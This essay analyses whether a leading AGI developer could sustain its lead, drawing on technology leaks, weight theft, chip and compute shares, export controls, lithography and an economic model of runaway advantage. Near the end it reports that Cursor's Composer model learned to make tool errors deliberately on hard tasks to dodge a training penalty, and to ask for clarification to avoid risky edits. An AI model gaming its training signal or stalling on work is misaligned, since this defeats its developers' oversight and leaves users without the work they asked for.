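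The bans did not stop the technology from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 without telling anyone what he knew. Merchants in Rhode Island already had copies of English spinning machines but could not make them work well. Slater built better ones largely from memory, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, took wool-spinning machinery to what is now Belgium around 1799. The American merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills from 1810 to 1812, studied their power looms, and had a working version in Massachusetts by 1814.

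The British government could not check what everyone who left the country knew, and foreign investors would pay skilled workers far more than they earned at home. Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces under false descriptions. Many machine makers wanted to sell abroad and pressed Parliament to let them.

Still, Slater's mill came 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769. The bans may have caused part of that delay, though America also had a war of independence to fight and few skilled mechanics. A leader may benefit a lot from such a delay even if rivals eventually learn its secrets. If everything, including the copying, had happened 100 times as fast, the delay would have been about two and a half months.

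### Would AGI leak less?

Kokotajlo thinks leaks and spying would matter much less once AI did the research. Few people, perhaps none, would know the important secrets, so rivals would have almost nobody to hire or bribe. The leader could stop its AI systems from talking to outsiders much more easily than it could silence a whole industry, and better AI would help it defend its computers. If it sold only a weaker model, rivals could distill only that one.

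He adds that people copy at human speed. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. Suppose that copying the next such advance would take the same amount of work, while the leader's research runs at 100 times today's pace:

| How fast the follower copies | Time to copy the advance | Leader's progress meanwhile, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 4 months | 33 years |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 3.3 years |
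| 100 times as fast | 29 hours | 4 months |

Kokotajlo argues that if a follower had only human researchers, any technology it copied would be long obsolete by the time it finished. Davidson objects that the follower would have AI too. A copier has clues the inventor lacked, such as a finished product, so he sees no reason for AI to speed up copying less than invention. Davidson is right if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the follower is six months behind in a very fast software explosion.

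Evidence from 2026 supports part of the case for secrecy. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. But OpenAI still matched Mythos Preview on most of CAISI's tests within weeks. OpenAI evidently had strong research of its own and didn't need Anthropic's answers. A rival with its own AI researchers could rediscover secrets in the same way, and would be more confident of success if it knew what the leader had achieved. Leaders often reveal this, as OpenAI did when it published its Navier–Stokes solution and showed that AI could do such work.

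Keeping the best model private also costs money, and it costs more when competitors are close. In May 2026 the leading American companies were less than four months apart. If the leader had held each new model back for a year, it would have been selling a product about eight months behind its nearest competitor's, and many customers would have left. A company two years ahead could hold its models back for 18 months and still sell the best one on the market. Secrecy therefore costs less as a lead grows, which helps a company that is already far ahead much more than one that is still trying to get there. As in Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas, a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself still gains from everything its rivals publish.

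One weakness in the argument that AGI would leak less is that the model itself could be stolen. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters, the reported size of Z.ai's next flagship, would take up about 3 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five levels of security and concluded that the highest, meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was not yet achievable. Reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not expect them to stop the most sophisticated states.

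AI companies have already lost secrets to much less capable people. In 2023, Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public website about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over the course of a year, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

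AGI would reduce the number of people who could leak secrets, but it would also put more of the leader's knowledge into one file. The Rhode Island merchants already had the machines, but they needed Slater because he knew how to make them work. DeepSeek could study o1's answers, but it had to supply its own researchers. Someone who stole an AGI would get researchers as well, because copies of it could do the research and improve themselves. The thief's lag would shrink to roughly the age of the stolen model if the thief had enough chips to run as many copies as the leader did.

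## Checking whether rivals have the chips and money to catch up

A rival that copied the leader's method or stole its model would still need chips to use it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees", whose number depends on how much compute a country has. A rival with the leader's AGI but only a seventh of its chips could run one AI researcher for every seven of the leader's. It would also have fewer chips for experiments and training the next model, so it would probably start to fall behind again.

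### Who has the world's AI chips

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, which convert every AI chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. Most of it is in the United States:

| Who | Share of world AI compute | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Chips supplied since 2022 |
| China, including chips it makes itself | About 10% | Chips supplied since 2022 |
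| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (owned) | 71% | End of 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (used) | 20% to 30% | End of 2025 |

The national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the company shares come from its *Hyperscalers control most compute* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The rows overlap because the companies that own chips often rent them out. Google owns the most chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

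OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used an average of 7% to 10% of the world's compute each, so a typical leading American developer has about as much as all of China owns. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals therefore matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one company to match the American leaders. China probably could for a single large training run, but it would have to take the chips from every other Chinese user, and it would still have far fewer chips than the United States for running the finished model.

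China also uses chips that it does not own. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that renting from American cloud companies could already be raising China's compute by more than 60%. If all of that came out of the American share, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from about seven to one to about four to one. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had also brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

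China's own factories cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap is wider when measured in H100-equivalents, with 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch's ranges. Google's chips add to the American lead. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of them reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

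Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

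Chinese companies also have less money. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese government could pay for more chips, but that wouldn't help much while nobody may legally sell them to China.

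### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic used this imbalance in May 2026 to argue for tighter controls. In its policy paper's first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, limits sales of chipmaking equipment and cracks down on distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States does little, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

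The paper gives Huawei's output as 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. They are from his "aggressive" case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic chose the figures more favourable to Huawei, and Epoch's later estimate supports the 2026 figure.

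Huawei can make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, but China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. The gap between the countries is smaller because Huawei made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Kyle Chan, and Chinese developers also use smuggled and rented American chips.

Anthropic attributes its figure of an elevenfold American advantage to "one study". The figure is a plausible forecast of what would happen if Washington tightened its restrictions. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. If Nvidia could sell China as many of its older H200 chips as it liked, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The Trump administration announced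 in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, so American policy has loosened as well as tightened.

The paper gives no calculation for the lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible. McGuire reports that the compute used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a follower's compute grows equally fast from a lower level, the ratio between the two gives the follower's delay in reaching any given scale of training:

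| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months |
| 7 | 16 months |
| 11 | 20 months |
| 21 | 25 months |

Anthropic's range is therefore about what one would expect if compute alone decided who was ahead. On that basis, the present ratio of between four and seven would put Chinese models 12 to 16 months behind, but they were only about four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. Factors other than compute have therefore narrowed the gap, and tighter controls would have to remove most of their effect for Anthropic's forecast to come true.

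Anthropic is not neutral on this subject or on distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during Donald Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating the controls. The chip figures are still sound, but the forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead deserves more suspicion because nobody outside the company can check it.

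Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper's short deadline in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him throughout that AGI is two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to change the balance of power, he argues, the drawbacks of the controls matter more, because they may push China to build a chip industry that later controls could not affect. Anthropic answers that China began its big chip programmes before the controls and that they have achieved little. The disagreement is largely about timing. Controls that hold China back until 2030 are very useful to the United States if AGI arrives in 2028, but may harm it if AGI arrives in 2040.

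### How Chinese companies have kept up

The controls did not stop Chinese models from gaining ground in CAISI's tests in mid-2026. Kyle Chan thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because American researchers recognise many Chinese advances as original.

Several of these advances save compute. Chinese developers rely heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the model works on each token. DeepSeek and Moonshot have reduced the compute needed to handle long texts. Alibaba and Moonshot store the numbers in some of their models in four bits, which takes a quarter of the memory of the common 16-bit format. Chinese companies have a strong reason to look for such savings because they are short of chips, but American companies can use the same methods, especially once someone publishes them. If both sides become twice as efficient, the Americans still have four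 to seven times as much effective compute.

Cheap electricity helps China use weaker chips. Huawei makes up for their weakness by connecting hundreds or thousands of them, which takes more power. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). China can afford that much power, about two kilowatts per H100-equivalent. But cheap power can't make up for a shortage of chips, and the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

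China also has many capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. If one or two fail, others can take their place. But they share a small supply of chips. If ten companies split China's 10% of world compute equally, each would have 1%, compared with 7% to 10% for a typical American leader.

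Meituan's LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, is perhaps the best evidence that China could manage without Nvidia. Gul reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and the model soon became one of the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek, however, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

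### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the bill would redefine "exports" to include remote access, and that cloud companies might then have to verify their customers' identities.

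The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for the bill. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). A Chinese company could still try to rent computing power through a foreign front company, so much of the rule's effect will depend on how carefully data centres check their customers.

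If King's estimate is right and the rule ended all such renting, China would lose about 38% of the compute it now uses, equal to about four months of growth at the rate in the table above. Companies that depend more on rented chips would lose more. Moonshot is apparently one of them, and it reportedly expected the time between its major models to double without foreign compute. That was a forecast, and the rule is only a few weeks old, too recent for its effects to appear in any measured gap. Moonshot also has a reason to make the damage sound severe if it hopes to persuade Washington to change the rule.

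### Why China still cannot make the best chips

DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, but China has spent many years trying to make the most advanced chips and is still well behind. The hardest part is extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print the smallest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China.

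The principle is publicly known. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the process runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors so smoothly that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. The machine also has to position each silicon wafer to within about a nanometre, and keep doing so for months with few breakdowns.

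A rival with the blueprints would still not know how to polish such mirrors, or why a light source has lost a fifth of its power overnight. ASML and its suppliers learned these things by building machines, watching them fail and trying again. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2018 or 2019. They also had to learn to make chips with it, which takes suitable chemicals, nearly perfect masks (the templates for the pattern) and much practice in finding what ruins a wafer.

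Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that putting such a machine to practical use was probably still years away. Epoch, in an analysis updated in September, does not expect Chinese machines to make a difference until after 2030. ASML needed about 12 years to get from its prototypes to mass production. The Chinese team may be much quicker, because it knows that the technology works and includes people who helped to build it. But even if it took half as long, it would not reach mass production until about 2031.

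Until then, Chinese factories have to use older machines, which print with a longer wavelength of light. They can make fine patterns by exposing each layer several times, but every extra step costs money and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its most advanced mass-production process. Nvidia's newest chips, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, fit about 224 million into the same area.

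A lead based on skill in making physical things can therefore last for decades, even when rivals know how the technology works and have huge budgets. AGI might shorten the learning by suggesting better experiments, but someone would still have to polish the mirrors and process the wafers. The lead in lithography also belongs to ASML, not to an AI developer. An American company with AGI would keep this advantage over China only as long as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan kept selling to America and refused to sell to China. ASML has had a monopoly for years without coming close to dominating the world, and governments decide which countries it may sell to.

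### Could the leader buy up most of the compute?

Export controls don't protect one American company from another. To get more compute than its American rivals, a leading company would have to outbid them.

Better AI would make it easier for the leader to outbid followers for chips. Suppose that a chip earns $3 an hour running a follower's model and $12 an hour running the leader's. The leader could offer the chip's owner $6 an hour and still make a large profit, while the follower would lose money by matching the offer. A lead in AI could therefore become a lead in compute, which would widen the lead in AI.

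Compute is also growing so fast that who buys the next chips matters more than who owns the current ones. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the last 12 months' sales make up about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold, so a company that bought every new chip for a year would own more than half of the world's total.

It would need an extraordinary amount of money. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to figures Kyle Chan gave Congress. A developer could rent chips and pay as it went, but the owners would know how much the chips were worth to it. In the example above, they could ask for $11 an hour and keep most of the gains.

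Many of those owners are also the leader's rivals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google would be foolish to rent Anthropic so many chips that Google's own AI division fell hopelessly behind. Google is in the best position to build a large lead in compute, since it owns more chips than anyone else and designs its own.

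The supply of new chips is also limited. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a strained supply chain for advanced processors, memory and the packaging that joins them, and new factories take years to build. A leading developer can now increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking chips from other uses. Going from 10% of the world's compute to 50% would give it a one-off fivefold increase, but after that its compute could grow little faster than total production. Nvidia would also have good reason to keep selling to many customers, because a single dominant buyer could force its prices down.

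Power is also a limit. The largest data centres now need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a company with half the world's AI chips would need dozens of such sites. New power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres themselves. But a leader could avoid some of this delay by renting data centres that already have power, if their owners were willing.

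American competition law would probably do less to stop a leader from buying a lot of chips than from buying Nvidia or a large cloud company. The law restricts mergers that would substantially reduce competition, but it treats heavy purchasing differently. In 2007 the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had driven a rival sawmill out of business by paying too much for logs. The court ruled that the rival had to prove that the bidding had made Weyerhaeuser sell at a loss, and that Weyerhaeuser was likely to recover the loss later. A rival would probably struggle to prove this against a leader that used its chips profitably.

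Even a strong antitrust case might be decided too late to stop one company from buying up the chips. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. A software intelligence explosion could be over long before a court ruled, so a government would probably have to use emergency powers instead.

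## Testing whether an economic lead would feed on itself

A country that used better AI to outbid its rivals for chips, and then used the chips to improve its AI, would have an economic lead that fed on itself. RAND calls such a lead a "decisive economic advantage" once it grows so fast that the follower could not realistically restore the balance in time. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a mathematical model of two rival economies to find out when this would happen. The model does not cover whether the leader would, or could, turn its wealth into political or military power.

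### The model's four gaps

Sytsma compares the leader and the follower in four ways:

- technology (x), or how good their AI is;
- deployment (z), or how much of the economy's work AI does;
- hardware (h), or the chips, data centres and power available to run the AI;
- income (y), or output per person.

Each gap, marked Δ, is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 means ten times and 4.6 means a hundred times. Four equations connect the gaps:

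rate of change of Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh, if this is above zero)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in the last equation, because AI can't produce anything without chips to run on.

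| Symbol | Meaning | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI more widely improves it | 0 to 1 |
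| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years when nothing else affects it, because the follower catches up by copying. If λx is positive, a leader with better AI improves its AI faster, so the gap widens.

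Sytsma based the range for λz partly on smartphone adoption, which went from 10% to 50% of users in four years, and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There was no similar historical record for β and ρ, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1.

### Three ways a lead could run away

In an intelligence explosion, λx is positive, so the technology gap widens even without feedback from the rest of the economy. The other gaps widen as a result.

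A loop between deployment and learning could have the same effect even if λx were negative. Better AI gets used more (ρ), and wider use provides data and experience that improve the AI (β). Suppose that the head start is over, hardware is plentiful and the deployment gap has settled at the level that the technology gap supports. That level is ρ·Δx divided by the size of λz. Putting it into the technology equation shows that the gap keeps growing if

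βρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

The third route is reinvestment. When hardware is short, the leader can run only as much AI as its chips allow, so better technology no longer increases use directly. It has to raise income first, which pays for more chips (μ), which allow more use and more learning. If capital adjusts quickly, the condition becomes

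βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases. In each, the leader gets a head start of 0.5 a year for six months in technology, deployment and hardware, which puts it roughly 28% ahead in all three. These are the two tests for each case:

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx·(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Converges |
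| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Lasts but stays bounded |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Diverges |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Diverges |

In the "scaling wall" case, AI learns little from use and rivals catch up quickly, so the lead fades. In the "development flywheel" case, rivals catch up faster than in the "stable gap" case, but β and ρ are both 0.9, and the loop between them outweighs the faster catch-up.

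The "stable gap" case passes the first test easily, so with plentiful hardware the lead would feed on itself. But deployment soon grows faster than the leader's stock of chips, and after that the second test applies. The case fails it because only a small part of the leader's extra income goes into hardware. The gap then shrinks, but so slowly that it would take about 32 years to halve, so in this model a lead can outlast a generation without feeding on itself.

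A hardware shortage also slows the process by which an economic lead feeds on itself. The leader's gap would double about every year with plentiful chips, but it doubles about every four and a half years with scarce ones. The gap is measured as a logarithm, so a leader that starts twice as far along would be four times as far along after one doubling, 16 times after two and 256 times after three.

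### Four thousand simulated races

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusted quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gaps close | 844 | 21% |
| The gaps grow, but income differs by less than a hundredfold after 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
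| The income gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

For the leader to become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years, its economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If it then put 10% of its income into AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's total output on hardware every year. In the middle group, the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years. Those runs count as decisive economic advantages because the gap was still growing, but many governments would hardly notice a change that slow.

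A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common. With quick capital adjustment, the share of runs reaching one rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one. But the share in which the gaps closed stayed between 20% and 24% regardless of the head start's length. This follows from the equations, in which the head start sets the size of the initial gap and the other parameters determine whether it grows.

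An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs (96%). Those runs took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the other 82 usually took longer. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the 82, and the loop between deployment and learning drove only two. That loop rarely widens the gap much by itself because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of chips, as in the flywheel case.

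### Why 51% is not a probability

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. In about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, Sytsma therefore assumed from the start that technology was self-reinforcing. Since λz is always negative, every one of those runs had to diverge. At most about 1,500 runs could have converged, and 844 did.

About 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold income gap, but only about 5% of the runs without one did. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but gave an explosion a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%. We can't use the simulations to judge whether 10% is too low, because that depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is an input to the model.

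Sytsma based the top of the range for λx on Eth and Davidson's work on automated research. Sytsma assumed that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the advantage would remain after copying. This gives 0.53 a year, rounded down to 0.5. The half and the quarter are rough assumptions, and halving either would halve the result.

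The model also misuses this number. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader would pull away, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The model understates the leader's speed at smaller gaps and overstates it at larger ones.

### Acting after the leader is five times richer

Sytsma also reran the extreme cases with the follower acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on chips and supply chains, which weaken the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its investment in hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

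| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted, with an explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. The figures for cases without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

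Denial does poorly against an explosion partly because of how Sytsma defined the policy. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. The positive values of λx run up to 0.5, so a cut that small would bring only about one in eight of them to zero or below. Denial might work much better for a follower that could do more damage to the leader's research, for example by sabotage, and might achieve nothing for one that could do less.

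Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the explosion cases, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early. It fits the other cases less well because, at the same fivefold gap, going from weak to strong denial raised the success rate from 30% to 93%, while starting strong denial earlier made little difference.

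The model does not cover whether a follower could carry out such a policy. In reality, the United States is ahead and restricts the chips China can buy. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would probably have much less to withhold.

### Feedback that never changes

Every number in the table of symbols stays the same for 20 years except the leader's head start, which fades. Holding the value constant matters most for λx. If λx is 0.5 and the leader's technology starts out 65% better than the follower's, then, counting only this feedback, it would be about nine times as good after three years and more than 400 times as good after five. After 20 years the ratio would have more than 4,700 digits, which is impossible in any real economy.

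If software reached its limits after three years instead, and λx then fell to −0.15, the ninefold lead would shrink to about threefold in under five years. By then, the leader would need to have turned its better AI into more lasting assets, such as factories.

The feedback could also get stronger, and λx could turn positive, once AI does most of the research. There is little sign of a positive λx yet, because the leading American companies have stayed close together.

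Sytsma's model also assumes that catch-up does not get stronger, relative to the gap, as the gap widens. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catch-up were stronger at wider gaps, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

How large the gap becomes depends on the strength of the opposing pull. If the gap is measured as the natural log of the ratio between leader and follower, it might grow by 10% of its own size each year, less a pull that rises with its square. If the pull is 0.02 times the square, the gap stops growing when the leader is about 150 times ahead. If it is 0.05 times the square, the gap stops growing at about seven times. A 150-fold lead might let the leader dominate the world, while a sevenfold lead is smaller than many differences in income between countries today. The basic model,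 which leaves out the pull, would show endless divergence in both cases.

Secrecy could weaken this effect by hiding what a follower would copy. A very poor follower might also lack the chips and engineers to use what it copied. Even so, leaving out stronger catch-up entirely favours divergence and probably makes the hundredfold outcomes look more common than they should.

### Work that still needs people

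Sytsma treats AI as a perfect replacement for human workers and assumes it is between 1 and 16 times as productive. The top figure assumes that an AI works all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as someone on a 40-hour week, and is also four times as efficient. Many definitions of AGI imply that it could do workers' jobs entirely, whereas most economists assume that technology on balance makes workers more useful.

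This assumption has a large effect on how much a lead in deployment is worth. Suppose that the follower's AI could do as much work as its people do, and that the leader has 100 times as much AI per person. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between AI and people:

| How well AI replaces people | Leader's effective workforce divided by the follower's |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 50 |
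| Well (elasticity of 2) | 30 |
| Badly (elasticity of 0.5) | 2 |

In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. But the appendix covers only elasticities above 1, where enough AI can make up for a shortage of people. In the last row of the table, AI cannot make up for that shortage, and even a million times as much AI would give the leader only twice the follower's effective workforce.

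It is reasonable to assume that AI can perfectly replace human workers in an economy with both AGI and capable robots, but much less so in the first years after AGI. People might still do most building, nursing and repair work in those years, and laws might still require a human doctor or judge. A leader could then have far better AI than its rivals but only a moderately larger economy.

The model also leaves out trade, except for flows of capital. If the leader sold its AI abroad, the follower's economy would grow too, but the follower might then have less reason to develop its own AI.

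### How much would AI have to learn from use?

Without an intelligence explosion, a runaway lead depends mainly on β and μ. The next table uses a λx of −0.15 and a λh of −0.235, the middle of its range, on the assumption that hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly. Sytsma treats a μ of 0.1 as roughly equivalent to investing an extra 10% of national output in AI infrastructure each year, and the last column uses the same conversion.

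| β | Technology gained in a year by a leader that runs twice as much AI | Reinvestment needed for a runaway lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3% of output |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 18% |

Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 2% of American output, so spending of 3% or 5% is easy to imagine. Sytsma compares 10% to a wartime mobilisation, and 18% is far outside the range in the simulations. So unless AI learns a great deal from being used, an economic lead would not feed on itself in peacetime.

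Companies have begun to measure such learning. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses to the model's work, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. Small gains like these could add up if Cursor kept repeating them.

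The same training also taught the model bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples from the training data if the model used a software tool incorrectly. The model therefore learned to make such errors when a task looked too hard, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask users for clarification to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected both problems, but they show why ten times as many users might not provide ten times as much useful training.

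Meta tried something similar with the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased use of the product in week-long tests. The largest gain was 19.4%, on a measure of how deeply people engaged. But users' reactions were too noisy to be the main guide, so Meta relied mostly on trained annotators' judgements. A rival with fewer users could hire annotators too, though it would have fewer real conversations for them to judge.

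Neither company measured what a rival with less data would have achieved, and neither set of results concerns general ability. Web search offers a better comparison, because Google has had many more users than Microsoft's Bing for years. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used Bing's internal records to estimate how much Google's data would help Bing. They found that Bing's users would click on a result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. Each tenfold increase in data produced roughly the same small gain, so each additional search helped less than the one before.

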